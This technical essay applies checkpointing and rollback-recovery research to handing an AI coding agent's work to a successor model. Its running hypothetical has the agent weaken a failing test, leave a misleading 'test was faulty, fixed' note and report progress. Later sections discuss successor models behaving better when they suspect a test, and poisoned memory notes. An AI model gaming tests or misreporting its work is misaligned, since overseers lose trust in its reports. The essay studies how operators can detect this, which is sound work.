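*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, calls the saved state of a whole system consistent if every message recorded as received in one program's state is also recorded as sent in the sender's state. A message can be recorded as sent but not yet received, because it may still be on its way.

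Programs on different machines have no common clock, so they can't all save at the same instant. In *Distributed Snapshots*, Chandy and Lamport (1985) show what can go wrong with two processes (running programs), p and q, that pass a single token back and forth. If an observer records p while it holds the token, then records the channel between p and q while the token is travelling, the combined record contains two tokens. If the observer instead records the channel before p sends the token, and both processes just after, the record contains no token.

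Their algorithm avoids this without stopping either process. It uses an extra message called a marker:

1. p records its own state and sends a marker to q before it sends anything else.
2. When the marker arrives, q records its own state and records the channel from p as empty. It then sends a marker back to p before it sends anything else.
3. p lists every message that arrives from q after step 1 and before q's marker. That list is the recorded state of the channel from q.

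Suppose p records its state while it holds the token, then sends the marker, then the token. The marker reaches q first, so q records that it has no token. Both channels are empty, so the snapshot correctly contains one token. If the token could overtake the marker, q would record that it has the token too, and the snapshot would contain a second, so the algorithm needs channels that deliver messages in order.

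The snapshot may record a state the system was never in. Suppose p records its state, sends the marker and then sends a message to q. Before the marker arrives, q sends its own message. In the snapshot, q has sent its message and p hasn't, although p sent first. Chandy and Lamport proved that the system could have passed through the recorded state on its way from its state when the snapshot began to its state when the snapshot ended, so it can safely resume from there.

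### The domino effect

If programs save without coordinating, one rollback can force another. Suppose the coder and the reviewer each save right after reading a message and before answering it.

| Order | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Coder sends message 1, and reviewer reads it |
| 2 | Reviewer saves checkpoint R1 |
| 3 | Reviewer sends message 2, and coder reads it |
| 4 | Coder saves checkpoint C1 |
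| 5 | Coder sends message 3, and reviewer reads it |
| 6 | Reviewer saves checkpoint R2 |
| 7 | Reviewer sends message 4, and coder reads it |
| 8 | Coder saves checkpoint C2 |
| 9 | Coder sends message 5, and reviewer reads it |
| 10 | Coder fails |

The coder returns to C2, which cancels message 5. The reviewer has read message 5, so it must return to R2, which cancels message 4. But C2 was saved after the coder read message 4, so the coder has to go back to C1, which cancels message 3. R2 was saved after the reviewer read message 3, and the rollbacks continue until both agents are back at the beginning, unable to use any of the four checkpoints they saved. Randell described this chain reaction in the 1970s and called it the domino effect.

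The coder's checkpoint C2 was already useless before the coder failed, because the reviewer had saved no checkpoint that matched it. A matching checkpoint would have to come after the reviewer sent message 4, which C2 records, and before the reviewer read message 5, which the coder sent after C2.

Netzer and Xu (1993), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Consistent Global Snapshots*, proved the general condition, which is that a checkpoint can belong to a consistent state of the whole system if and only if no zigzag path leads from it back to itself. Quaglia (1999), in *Consistent Checkpointing in Distributed Computations*, explains that a zigzag path is a chain of messages in which each message after the first leaves a process in the same interval between two checkpoints in which the previous message arrived, or in a later one. Within an interval, the next message may leave before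 the previous one arrives. C2 has such a path back to itself, consisting of message 5, which leaves the coder after C2, followed by message 4, which reaches the coder before C2.

An extra checkpoint can break such a path. If the reviewer had saved after sending message 4 and before reading message 5, C2 would have had a partner. Some systems attach checkpoint information to ordinary messages so that the receiver can tell when it needs to save before reading a message. Others have all the processes save together, as in Chandy and Lamport's algorithm.

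The domino effect matters for AI agents that share a message board or memory store. Restoring one of the agents in the Hugging Face attack to an earlier state would have left its messages in many other agents' contexts.

### A consistent checkpoint can hold the error

A checkpoint can still be wrong when the conversation, files and notes all agree. At step 30, the coding agent's conversation shows that it edited a test, the file contains the edited test, and the notes describe the test as fixed. A successor that starts from this checkpoint inherits the whole error.

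Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, studied this problem in large scientific computers, where a fault can corrupt data without stopping the program. If the computer saves a checkpoint before anyone notices the fault, that checkpoint is corrupt too, so the computer has to keep several checkpoints.

How many it needs depends on how late the discovery can be. Suppose the software saves every *T* steps and somebody always finds an error within *L* steps. Between the error and its discovery, the software saves at most *L* ÷ *T* checkpoints, rounded up, and all of them may contain the error. It needs one more from before the error, so

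checkpoints to keep = ⌈*L* ÷ *T*⌉ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose the software saves at the start of every tenth step. The coding agent weakens the test at step 12, and the operator finds out at step 40, which is 28 steps later. The formula gives ⌈28 ÷ 10⌉ + 1 = 4.

| Checkpoint | Contains the weakened test? |
|---|---|
| Step 10 | No |
| Step 20 | Yes |
| Step 30 | Yes |
| Step 40 | Yes |

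Of these, only the checkpoint from step 10 is safe. If the software had kept only three checkpoints, it would have deleted that one, and the successor would have had to restart from the original files.

Operators rarely know the longest possible delay, and a misleading note in a memory store may go unnoticed for months. Aupy and colleagues therefore calculated the risk of keeping too few checkpoints when delays vary. If short delays are common and long ones increasingly rare (an exponential distribution), then once somebody has found an error, the chance that *k* checkpoints don't reach back far enough is at most

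e^(−(*k* − 1) × *T* ÷ *D*),

where *D* is the average delay. With a checkpoint every 10 steps and an average delay of 20 steps, four checkpoints leave a risk of up to 22%. Eight reduce it to 3%, and eleven to 0.7%.

It seems natural to save more often when errors take longer to find, but Aupy and colleagues showed that this doesn't help. If the system can keep every checkpoint, the best interval is approximately

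√(2 × *C* × *M*) + *C*,

where *C* is the time it takes to save and *M* is the average time between errors. The delay *D* doesn't appear. A late discovery wastes the work done between the error and its discovery, however often the system saved in the meantime. Late discovery is a reason to keep old checkpoints for longer.

To use the formula, someone must be able to tell when the error happened. This is easy for the coding agent, because the trajectory contains the edit. If the agent had instead misread the specification, there might be no single action that shows when it went wrong.

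An operator could then test the checkpoints. If an error stays in the state once introduced, every checkpoint before the error is good and every later one is bad. The operator can start in the middle and halve the range with each test, so finding the last good checkpoint among 15 takes four tests. This search fails if the first model later removed the visible sign of the error but kept code that depended on it.

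### Checking before saving

Another approach is to check the state immediately before saving it. If the check catches every error, one checkpoint is enough, because the system never saves a bad state. Aupy and colleagues point out that the drawback is the time the checks take.

The basic trade-off is easy to work out. Let *C* be the time to save, *V* the time to check, *T* the time from one check to the next and *M* the average time between errors. If errors are rare and restoring a checkpoint takes almost no time, the share of time lost is about

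(*C* + *V*) ÷ *T* + *T* ÷ *M*.

The first term is the time spent on checking and saving. The second is the work lost to errors. A silent error is found only at the next check, and the system then throws away everything since the previous one. The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

*T* = √(*M* × (*C* + *V*)).

Suppose saving takes 1 minute, checking takes 4 minutes and an error occurs every 500 minutes on average. The best interval between saves is √(500 × 5) = 50 minutes, and the system loses 10% of its time to checking and saving and another 10% to errors. If errors were detected immediately, the system would need no checks. It could save about every 32 minutes and lose about 6% of its time in total, about a third of the 20% it loses when errors are silent.

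When saving takes much less time than checking, saving several times for each check can make sense. Aupy and colleagues place the last save in each round directly after the check, before anything new can corrupt the state. If the check fails, some of the earlier, unchecked saves in the round may still be usable.

This pattern suits agents. Copying a conversation and a folder of files takes seconds, while a useful check may mean running the original tests or asking a person to review the work. The software could save every ten steps, have someone check every fifty, and mark which checkpoints passed. An operator who changes models would then have one state to trust and several more recent ones to inspect. (The next section covers what such a check should test.)

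### Saving work and losing work

Keeping old checkpoints doesn't help if the system has to preserve its latest work. In *Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery*, Lowell, Chandra and Chen (2000) asked when an operating system could recover any program without the user noticing the failure. They proved that the need to preserve the latest work sometimes makes recovery impossible.

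The first difficulty is that some events are unpredictable. Suppose a program flips a coin, displays "heads" and then halts before saving anything. After it restarts, it flips again and displays "tails". No correct run could have displayed both. The program should have saved the result of the flip before displaying it.

The Save-work theorem generalizes this for failures in which a program stops without damage to its data. Recovery from such failures always looks correct to the user if and only if the program saves the result of each unpredictable event before that result can affect anything the user sees or anything another save preserves. (Repeated output doesn't count as incorrect.) For each of four programs, Lowell and colleagues found a way to follow this rule that slowed the program by at most 12% when using fast, reliable memory.

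The second theorem covers bugs that damage a program's data before it crashes. Lowell and colleagues call a stretch of a run a dangerous path if a crash is certain to follow, or if avoiding the crash depends on something that can't be expected to change during recovery. User input is an example, since the user will probably type the same thing again, but the timing of two messages may well differ on the next attempt. The Lose-work theorem states that a general-purpose recovery system is guaranteed a chance of recovery if and only if the program never saves on a dangerous path.

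The two rules conflict in a run like this one:

1. Two messages arrive in an unlucky order, which sends the program towards a bug.
2. The bug damages the program's data.
3. The program displays something to the user.
4. The program crashes on the damaged data.

Save-work requires a save between events 1 and 3, but Lose-work forbids any save between events 1 and 4, so the program can't satisfy both. Even a save between events 1 and 2, while the data is still sound, is fatal because the program will damage the data again after the restart.

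Lowell and colleagues measured part of this conflict by planting bugs in the text editor nvi and the database Postgres. They caused about 50 crashes for each of seven kinds of bug. In 37% of nvi's crashes and 33% of Postgres's, the program had saved after the bug took effect. When they turned the bug off and restarted each program from its last save, it recovered in exactly the cases where it had not saved after the bug took effect.

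How often the programs saved too late depended heavily on the kind of bug. They did so in more than 80% of crashes when the researchers deleted a branch (an instruction that chooses between two paths), but in only about 5% when the researchers left a variable without a starting value.

Lowell and colleagues' best-known figure is their estimate that the two rules conflict in more than 90% of failures caused by program bugs. They based it partly on the Michigan study of bug reports described earlier, by two of the same researchers, from which they concluded that at most 15% of bugs depend on temporary conditions. If about 65% of those leave a usable checkpoint, recovery is possible in about 10% of crashes (0.65 × 0.15). They admit that applying bug data from one set of programs to another is "somewhat questionable".

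Recovery was more successful with faults in the operating system, which often stopped the computer before they could damage a program's data. Out of 350 such crashes for each program, nvi failed to recover from 15% and Postgres from 3%.

AI agents differ from these programs in two ways. The first makes recovery easier, because a restart from the same checkpoint may go differently by chance, and changing the model alters the odds again. A path that is dangerous for one model may be safe for another. The second difference is that the developer's impossible requirement is user input, so it will still be there after the restart unless the developer changes it.

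The other difference makes recovery harder. Lowell and colleagues assumed that a program crashes before it displays anything wrong, although 7% to 9% of their runs with planted bugs gave wrong output without crashing. Agents usually fail this way. The coding agent never crashes, and it keeps saving while it reports steady progress.

The theorem also suggests that the checkpoint from step 10 may be less safe than it looks. Suppose that at step 8 the agent wrote a plan that included "get every test to pass, whatever it takes". At step 10 every test is still intact, but the saved context already contains the plan, which may lead a successor to make the same edit. An operator who looks only for the first bad edit would restore the plan as well.

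Lowell and colleagues recommend saving less of the state when a program can recompute some of it. For an agent, that could mean keeping the user's instructions, the original files and any code that has passed a check, and having the successor write its own plan. The old plan is easy to replace, and it may have caused the bad edit.

### What has to go back together

An agent's state is stored in several places, and ordinary tools restore them one at a time. Version control can return the files to step 10 without changing the conversation, and clearing the conversation doesn't change the files. The table shows what happens if the operator restores everything to step 10 except one item.

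| Item still at step 40 | What the successor faces |
|---|---|
| Conversation | It reads about edits that are no longer in the files |
| Files | It finds a weakened test with no record of who changed it or why |
| Memory store | Its context is clean until the software retrieves "test was faulty, fixed" |
| Other agents' work | They rely on code that no longer exists |
| Outside effects | It may repeat an action that has already happened |

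In the first row, the conversation records the result of an edit that is missing from the files. This matches the definition of an inconsistent state, with an edit in place of a message. The second row is the files-only handoff from the coding experiments.

Some material from after step 10 is worth keeping. If the developer wrote at step 25 that the program must also accept dates before 1900, a rollback would erase that instruction. Elnozahy and colleagues describe the usual solution, which is to save every incoming message before processing it and deliver it again after a rollback. An operator can do the same by keeping a separate log of the user's messages and giving the successor any that arrived after the checkpoint.

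The log should contain only what the user wrote, and perhaps tool results that the error didn't influence. Some recovery systems record every unpredictable event and replay it exactly to restore a program to the moment before it stopped. Lowell and colleagues show that such systems can't recover from bugs that damage data, because an exact replay recreates the damage. For the same reason, replaying the first model's messages and actions would weaken the test again.

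### Actions that nobody can take back

A rollback can only undo what the system controls. Elnozahy and colleagues note that a printer can't unprint a character and a cash machine can't recover money it has paid out. Their rule is that before a system sends any output to the outside world, it must make sure it can always recover the state that produced the output. After a rollback, its state is then still consistent with what others have already seen.

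The rule prevents contradictions but not mistakes. If the coding agent emails a customer at step 25 to say that all tests pass, the rule requires the operator to preserve the state at step 25, which contains the weakened test. The operator has to go back to step 10 anyway and accept that the customer will still have the email.

The operator can take a compensating action, a new action that makes up for an earlier one. Payment and booking systems routinely do this.

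| Action | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Charging a card | Refund | The customer was without the money for some days |
| Booking a room | Cancellation | Possibly a fee |
| Emailing a false report | Correction | The recipient may have acted on the report |
| Publishing a password | Changing the password | Anything that others copied while it worked |

Compensation moves the system forward to an acceptable state without restoring the old one. It can also go wrong; for example, a refund may fail, or two agents may each issue the same refund. When several actions depend on each other, it is usually safest to compensate for the latest action first.

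All this requires a list of outside actions that survives the rollback. The list should record what the first model did, whether each action succeeded and whether anyone has compensated for it. If the list were rolled back to step 10 with everything else, the successor would know nothing about the email. In the example from *Do Not Restart*, it might pay the same invoice twice. The safest source for the list is the software that carried out the actions, because the first model's account may contain the same mistakes as its other notes.

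Operators can keep the list short by delaying actions that they can't reverse. For example, an agent can write the email at step 25, and the software can hold it until the work has passed a check. If an action is urgent, delaying it may do more harm than occasionally having to correct it.

### Going back to the cause

Researchers have only begun to apply these ideas to language-model agents. Ding and colleagues found that work on agents with lasting memory focuses more on storing and retrieving information than on recovering from bad information, and they call rollback "the rarest capability". They propose a test that scores both the quality of an agent's answers and how its stored state changes and recovers.

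HerAgent, a system that prepares computers to run other people's software, does roll back. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HerAgent*, describe an agent setting up DataHub, a program with several parts. The agent's seventh command installed version 17 of Node, a tool that DataHub's web interface needs. This was the wrong version, but nothing failed until command 14, when the agent tested the interface.

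Returning to command 13 would have kept the wrong version of Node. Starting over would have discarded three good commands at the beginning. HerAgent instead groups commands into blocks, such as installing a programming language or preparing the tests, and saves a checkpoint after each block that passes its own check. If a later block fails, it works like this:

1. HerAgent first tries to repair the failed block, starting from the checkpoint before it.
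2. If that doesn't work, the model reads the error and the records of earlier blocks, and picks the block that probably caused the problem.
3. The software restores the checkpoint before that block and discards all later checkpoints.
4. HerAgent repairs the block and runs the later ones again.
5. When every block has passed, it runs the whole sequence once more on a clean machine.

For DataHub, this means restarting from the end of command 3. The checkpoint after the faulty block would not have helped, because a block's own check can pass even when the block has done the wrong thing.

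HerAgent rarely rolled back to an earlier block. It did so 20 times across four sets of tasks, and 14 of those rollbacks ended with working software. HerAgent tries a rollback only after simpler repairs have failed, so these were difficult cases. But Li and colleagues did not test the same cases without a rollback, or report how often the model picked the right block.

They also compared several ways of organising the work on 54 tasks, using GPT-5.4 each time. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

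| Unit of work | Recovery after a failure | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks by function | Repair the block, or roll back to an earlier one | 90.7% |
| Blocks by function | Rewrite the failed block | 74.1% |
| Eight fixed chunks | Repair the chunk, or roll back to an earlier one | 48.1% |
| Single commands | Repair on the spot and record the repair | 77.8% |
| Single commands | Roll back commands | 53.7% |
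| Whole script | Rewrite the script | 46.3% |

Going further back can't explain most of the gap between 90.7% and 53.7%. The gap amounts to 20 tasks, and HerAgent returned to an earlier block only twice on this set. Repairing blocks and checking them probably contributed much more.

The result for fixed chunks is more useful to operators deciding where to place checkpoints. Those runs could recover in the same ways as the full system, but their success rate was 42.6 points lower. A checkpoint placed after a fixed number of commands can fall in the middle of a job, when there is nothing complete to check. For the coding agent, saving after each finished and tested feature would probably work better than saving every ten steps.

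The last run on a clean machine matters too. In another version, HerAgent repaired failures as it went but did not add the repairs to its final script. Two thirds of the tasks seemed to be finished, but only 37% of all tasks passed on a clean machine. The others that had seemed finished depended on changes missing from the script. An operator could run the same check before a handoff by rebuilding the first model's work from its recorded steps on a clean machine and seeing whether it still runs. This check would miss the coding agent's weakened test, because the edit that weakened it is one of the recorded steps.

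HerAgent used the same model before and after each rollback. When it restored the machine, it kept the record of what had gone wrong on the first attempt, so the model could use it on the next. A new model that starts from the same checkpoint without that record might install the wrong version of Node again.

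## What should a test establish before the successor takes over?

A test should establish that the successor does acceptable work with the files and notes it will inherit. The operator has to run the successor with them and compare it with the same model working without them. Checking the first model's results isn't enough, because a result that looks right may depend on a bad file or a misleading note. Checking the files and notes themselves isn't enough either, because a successor may react badly to a record in which every statement is true.

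### What an acceptance test checks

In a recovery block, the acceptance test decides whether the system keeps the primary program's result or restores the checkpoint and runs an alternate. Hecht (1979), in *Fault-Tolerant Software*, called this test a critical feature of the method. Slivinski, Broglio and colleagues (1984), in *Study of Fault-Tolerant Software Technology*, reported that engineers still had no general way to design such a test or determine how effective it was.

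Most checks engineers use fall into four kinds. The table applies them to the coding agent, which edited the date test at step 12 and left the suite with 48 passing tests.

| Kind of check | Question | Example | Catches the edit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Does the result do what the user asked? | Run the original 48 tests | Yes, the original date test fails |
| Accounting | Is everything still there? | Count the tests | No, there are still 48 |
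| Reasonableness | Are the values, and the changes in them, plausible? | Look for tests that started to pass when the program had not changed | Yes |
| Internal structure | Are the files and data in a valid form? | Check that every test file loads and runs | No |

Quick checks can miss errors even in simple programs. Melliar-Smith (1983), in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, describes a sorting program whose test checks that the numbers are in order and their sum is unchanged. If the program receives 60, 10 and 40 and returns 10, 50 and 50, it passes. A full comparison with the original numbers would catch the mistake but take longer.

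A good test also has to check that the program did nothing else. Melliar-Smith proposed using the recovery cache, which already records every value the program changes. The test would tick off each change it checked, and any change left at the end would count as a failure. The recovery caches of the time didn't do this, although they could have.

This check would work well for the coding agent. Version control lists every file that differs from the original, and the operator can try to match each difference to something the developer asked for. The edited date test would have no match, because the developer asked for a repaired program, not a different test.

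The test must also accept an honest report of failure, because the date test contradicts the specification. If the operator accepts only "all 48 tests pass", a successor can get through by cheating but not by reporting the conflict. Melliar-Smith describes a recovery block whose later alternates do less than intended but report the shortfall, for instance by returning a valid list with the warning "lost item". The operator could similarly accept "47 tests pass and one contradicts the specification".

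### Why the test should be simple and independent

A complicated test has bugs too. It may reject good work or crash before it finishes. Melliar-Smith expected such problems to be rare if the test was much simpler than the program it checked. An error log also helps engineers find them, because it records every rejection. It doesn't record bad work that the test wrongly accepts, so engineers who learn only from the log will tend to make their tests more lenient.

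The test should also come from a different source than the program. Hecht wrote in *Fault-Tolerant Software for Real-Time Applications* that error detection has to be as independent as possible of the software it protects. If an agent misreads the specification and writes both the program and its tests, it will probably build the same mistake into both.

Melliar-Smith worked out how much this matters. Consider a program in which each piece of code calls five smaller pieces, and each of those calls five more, which makes 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 pieces. Each piece has a small chance *f* of making an error and is followed by a test that misses a share *g* of the errors that reach it. An error at the lowest level has to get past three tests, so the chance of an undetected error in the final result is about

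*f* × (*g* + 5*g*² + 25*g*³).

If each test misses 10% of errors, this comes to 0.175*f*, compared with 31*f* when there are no tests. The tests make the program about 177 times more reliable. Now suppose that a tenth of the errors come from a misunderstanding that every program and test shares, so no test catches them. The chance of an undetected error rises to

0.9 × 0.175*f* + 0.1 × 31*f* ≈ 3.3*f*,

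and the tests make the program only about 10 times more reliable. Adding more alternates hardly helps, since what limits the system is the errors that its tests accept.

Good tests take a lot of effort. Some engineers had suggested that a test should take a tenth as much effort as the work it checks, but Melliar-Smith thought it would often take about as much as the work. One way to reduce the effort is to check each change when the program makes it, instead of rechecking everything at the end. This is safe only if each check also confirms that nothing else changed. For a coding agent, checking each change would mean reviewing each edit during the run, before dozens of later edits build on it.

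### Measuring what a test catches

A test's coverage is the share of errors it catches. Engineers can measure it by planting known faults and counting how many the test finds.

*Automatically Generated Acceptance Test* (Protzel, 1988) describes such a test for a program in an imaginary missile defence system. The program read up to 100 radar points, checked 15 geometrical conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Protzel recorded the 15 answers and the decision as a 16-digit pattern of ones and zeros. To find which patterns a correct program produces, Protzel then ran a million random cases through three debugged versions of the program, which voted on the results.

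Only 208 of 65,536 possible patterns appeared. Protzel's acceptance test compared each new run's pattern with those 208 and warned if it was not among them. In preliminary results, the test detected every planted fault Protzel had examined.

That is complete coverage of a small set of known faults. A test can detect a fault while missing some of the errors it causes, and an operator who has to accept or reject a single result needs to know about those missed errors. Protzel explains that an error may get through by producing a pattern that is on the list because it is correct for some other input. In about 71% of the million cases, all 15 conditions were met and the program launched, so a bug that wrongly produced that pattern would look like the most common kind of run. The test can also give false alarms. At least six of the 208 patterns appeared only once in a million cases, which suggests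 that a correct program would occasionally produce a pattern not on the list.

An operator could build a similar list for agents from runs that people have checked. For each run, the software could record whether the agent edited a test, whether it ran the whole suite, whether it asked the user anything and whether it reported success. The checked runs might include none in which the agent edited a test, asked the user nothing and reported success.

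How often a check catches one kind of error is weak evidence of how often it will catch another. The consistency check that Gao and colleagues tested on memory notes, for instance, worked much better against direct attacks than against dormant ones. De Florio (2016), in *Application-level Fault-Tolerance Protocols*, points out more generally that a fault-tolerant program tries to handle only the faults its designers listed, and is no better protected against the rest than any other program.

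### The output, the state and the successor

Before changing models, an operator can test the first model's work, the state the successor will receive, and the successor's behaviour once it has that state. A good result on one doesn't imply a good result on the others.

The obvious way to test the coding agent's repaired program is to run the test suite. The suite passes at step 40 because the agent has weakened the test that would have failed. Melliar-Smith notes that a milder form of this problem is common. After many system failures, engineers found that an earlier test case had triggered the fault, but nobody had recognised the result as wrong.

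Testing the state means comparing the test files with the originals and checking each claim in the notes against the files. This would reveal both the weakened test and the misleading note. It could still miss a plan that includes "get every test to pass, whatever it takes", because that aim makes no factual claim to check, and a reviewer might reasonably read it as enthusiasm.

The operator can find out what the successor does with such a plan only by testing it. The operator could copy the whole state into an isolated environment, disable anything that reaches the outside world, and give the successor a new feature to build. One of the feature's tests would contradict the specification, as the date test did. The operator would then record whether the successor reports the conflict or edits the test.

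The results can differ in either direction. A careful successor might notice and fix the weakened test it receives, while a careless one might edit the new test even if the operator had cleaned up every file first. Melliar-Smith draws a similar distinction for databases, where replacing a faulty program doesn't correct the wrong entries it already wrote.

The trial is still necessary even if every file and note has been checked separately. De Florio and Blondia describe the end-to-end argument, a principle from network design. Even if a network never loses or corrupts data, the programs that send and receive a file still have to check that the complete file arrived correctly, because errors can occur before the data enters the network or after it leaves.

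### A trial with three arms

If the successor edits the new test in some of these runs, it might have done so without the inherited context too. To find out, the operator can run the same successor on the same task in three conditions, or arms:

- with the inherited context
- with no earlier context
- with a harmless context of the same length

Suppose the successor edits the test in 9% of runs with the inherited context, 2% with none and 3% with the harmless one.

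| Comparison | Difference | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited context minus no context | 7 points | The whole effect of handing over this context |
| Harmless context minus no context | 1 point | The effect of having a history of that length |
| Inherited context minus harmless context | 6 points | The effect of what this particular history contains |

In this case, shortening the history would help very little, and the operator should look for the harmful passages. If the harmless context had also produced 8%, removing those passages would not have been enough, and a short summary or a log file would have worked better.

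The choice of harmless context affects the result. It is better to use a record of the first model doing a similar task properly, with about as many steps and tool results as the inherited context. The operator should introduce both to the successor in the same words. A long extract from a novel would match the inherited context in length but differ in subject and layout. A record of the first model doing this same task well would contain useful answers, so the comparison would partly measure the value of those answers.

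All three arms should start from the same files. If the successor gets the edited files in one arm and the original files in another, the trial mixes the effect of the conversation with the effect of the files. To find out how much harm requires both together, which *The Handoff Tax* couldn't show, an operator can test all four combinations. With invented failure rates, the results might be:

| | Original files | Edited files |
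|---|---|---|
| No earlier context | 10% | 30% |
| Inherited context | 15% | 60% |

The context alone adds 5 points and the edited files alone add 20, but together they add 50. The other 25 points arise only when the successor has both, so correcting either one would prevent that part of the harm.

Using the same tasks in every arm also makes the trial more sensitive. Suppose an operator runs 100 tasks once with the inherited context and once without. The successor succeeds both times on 70 tasks, fails both times on 10, fails only with the context on 16, and fails only without it on 4. If the context made no difference, the last 20 tasks should split about evenly, and a split of 16 to 4 or worse in either direction would happen by chance about 1.2% of the time. If the operator ignored the pairing and simply compared 26 failures in 100 with 14 in 100, the calculated chance would be about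 3.4%.

### How many runs are enough?

A test without failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%. For 300 runs,

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

If the failure does not appear in about 300 test runs, the operator can say with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than about 1%. When no failures occur, dividing 3 by the number of runs approximates this upper limit.

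| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One failure in 300 runs raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%. Even a 1% rate may be too high for an agent that will take over thousands of tasks, and ruling out much lower rates requires many more runs.

Comparing two arms takes more runs than testing one. Suppose the successor fails in 1% of runs without the inherited context and 4% with it. An operator who wants an 80% chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5% significance level, needs roughly

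*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

runs in each arm. With *p*₁ = 0.01 and *p*₂ = 0.04, this gives 7.84 × 0.0483 ÷ 0.0009, or about 420. The operator would expect about 4 failures in one arm and 17 in the other. A trial with three arms of this size takes 1,260 runs, and even then one trial in five would miss the difference between 1% and 4%.

| Failure rate without context | Failure rate with context | Runs needed in each arm |
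|---|---|---|
| 45% | 60% | 170 |
| 1% | 4% | 420 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |

Small trials can be falsely reassuring. If the inherited context causes failures in 4% of runs, a trial of 30 runs has a 29% chance of showing none.

### One context or many?

These calculations assume independent runs. Three hundred runs from the same inherited context can be independent evidence about that context, because chance plays a part in each run, but they are weak evidence about other contexts.

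Suppose one in ten inherited contexts makes the successor fail half the time, and the rest cause no failures. The failure rate across all handoffs is then 5%. A researcher who picks one context at random and runs it 300 times has a 90% chance of seeing no failures and concluding that the rate is below 1%. Otherwise, the researcher will see about 150 failures and conclude that the rate is near 50%. Running 300 different contexts once each would produce about 15 failures, which gives an estimate close to the true rate.

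Statisticians describe this loss of information with the formula

equivalent independent runs = total runs ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*),

where *m* is the number of runs from each context and *r* is the correlation between two runs from the same context. In the example, *r* is about 0.47.

| Contexts | Runs from each | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 |
| 100 | 3 | 154 |
| 30 | 10 | 57 |
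| 1 | 300 | 2 |

The correlation will be lower if the contexts are more alike, and nobody can estimate it from a single context, such as the one recorded run in Menon and colleagues' first takeover experiment.

The right test design depends on the question. An operator with one interrupted task wants to know whether that context is safe for the chosen successor, so it makes sense to run the successor on it many times, preferably with varied follow-up tasks. A company that plans to switch models automatically across thousands of conversations needs a large sample of those conversations and only a few runs of each.

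### Using a model as the judge

Most operators can't read all the text that hundreds of runs produce, so they often ask a language model to judge the results. These judges tend to rate their own work too favourably, which is a reason to choose a model other than the first one or the successor.

A different model can still reach the wrong verdict if it reads the first model's justification. Suppose the judge receives the coding agent's full trajectory, including the note "test was faulty, fixed". The note plausibly explains the one change that the judge should question. If the judge accepts that explanation, it is no longer an independent check, because its verdict depends on the account of the model it was supposed to examine.

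A model seems unreliable at reviewing work in the same context that produced it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, most models rarely pointed out the misconduct in a record they were continuing. But nobody had asked them to review the record, and they might have pointed it out more often if asked directly.

Starting the review in a fresh context removes the original model's justification, but the coding experiments of 2026 suggest this is only part of the solution. They measured whether a successor completed the task, which usually requires finding the mistake first. Dropping the trajectory helped the strong successors in *The Handoff Tax*, but those in *SWE-Residual* still tended to overlook what was missing, even though they had no history at all. A tidy set of changes can persuade a reviewer even without an explanation.

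The order in which the judge receives the material could help with both problems:

1. The judge reads the user's messages and lists what the finished work must do and what the agent must not touch.
2. It then receives the original files and the changes, and checks them against its list.
3. It records a verdict.
4. Only then does it read the first model's explanation, and it records separately whether the explanation changes the verdict.

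The judge is more likely to notice something missing because it writes its list before it sees the work. The last step matters because some odd-looking changes have good reasons. If the explanation is that the user approved an edit, the judge can check the user's messages for the approval.

Operators can measure a judge's coverage in the same way that Protzel measured a test's, by planting errors in sound work. If a judge finds 45 of 50 planted errors, its coverage is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%. The operator should also give it sound work with no planted errors and count how often it objects. (Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, particularly if the same person plants them all.)

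Even if a judge has good coverage, its approval is weaker evidence when most of the handoffs it reviews are bad. Suppose it catches 90% of bad handoffs and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. If 100 of every 1,000 handoffs are bad, it approves 10 bad ones and 855 good ones, so about 1% of approved handoffs are bad. An operator who changes models because the first one failed might start with 600 bad handoffs in 1,000. The same judge then approves 60 bad ones and 380 good ones, so nearly 14% of approved handoffs are bad.

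### If the successor recognises the test

A serious objection to all such trials is that the successor may realise it is being tested and behave better than it would in real work. Some of the models Menon and colleagues studied suspected they were being tested.

Comparing runs with and without the inherited context can still understate how many failures the context adds, because the successor may behave better when it suspects a test. Suppose that in real work it would fail in 2% of tasks without the context and 8% with it, but that it never fails when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in half the runs of each kind, the trial will show failure rates of 1% and 4%. The context still appears to multiply the failure rate by four, but the measured difference is 3 percentage points instead of 6.

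The distortion is worse if suspicion is more common in one arm. A history full of blatant misconduct looks more like a test than an empty context does. If the successor suspects a test in three quarters of the runs with the inherited context and in none of the runs with an empty context, the trial will show 2% in both arms, and a harmful context will appear to have no effect.

The chance that the successor recognised it was in a trial weakens a good result much more than a bad one. If the successor edits tests, the operator has a clear reason to hold back the context. A model may occasionally misbehave because it takes the trial for a story, but the operator can't count on that explanation. If the successor does nothing wrong, the operator has learned only how it behaves when it may know it is in a trial.

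Realistic trials should make the successor less likely to suspect a test. Operators can use the actual interrupted conversation, the real files and the same tools, and continue with ordinary work instead of an obvious dilemma. They can also count how often the successor mentions a test in each arm. A large difference between the arms would suggest that the comparison is biased. A small difference would be only weak evidence against bias, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Discarding the runs that mention a test can introduce another bias, because those may be the runs with the most blatant histories.

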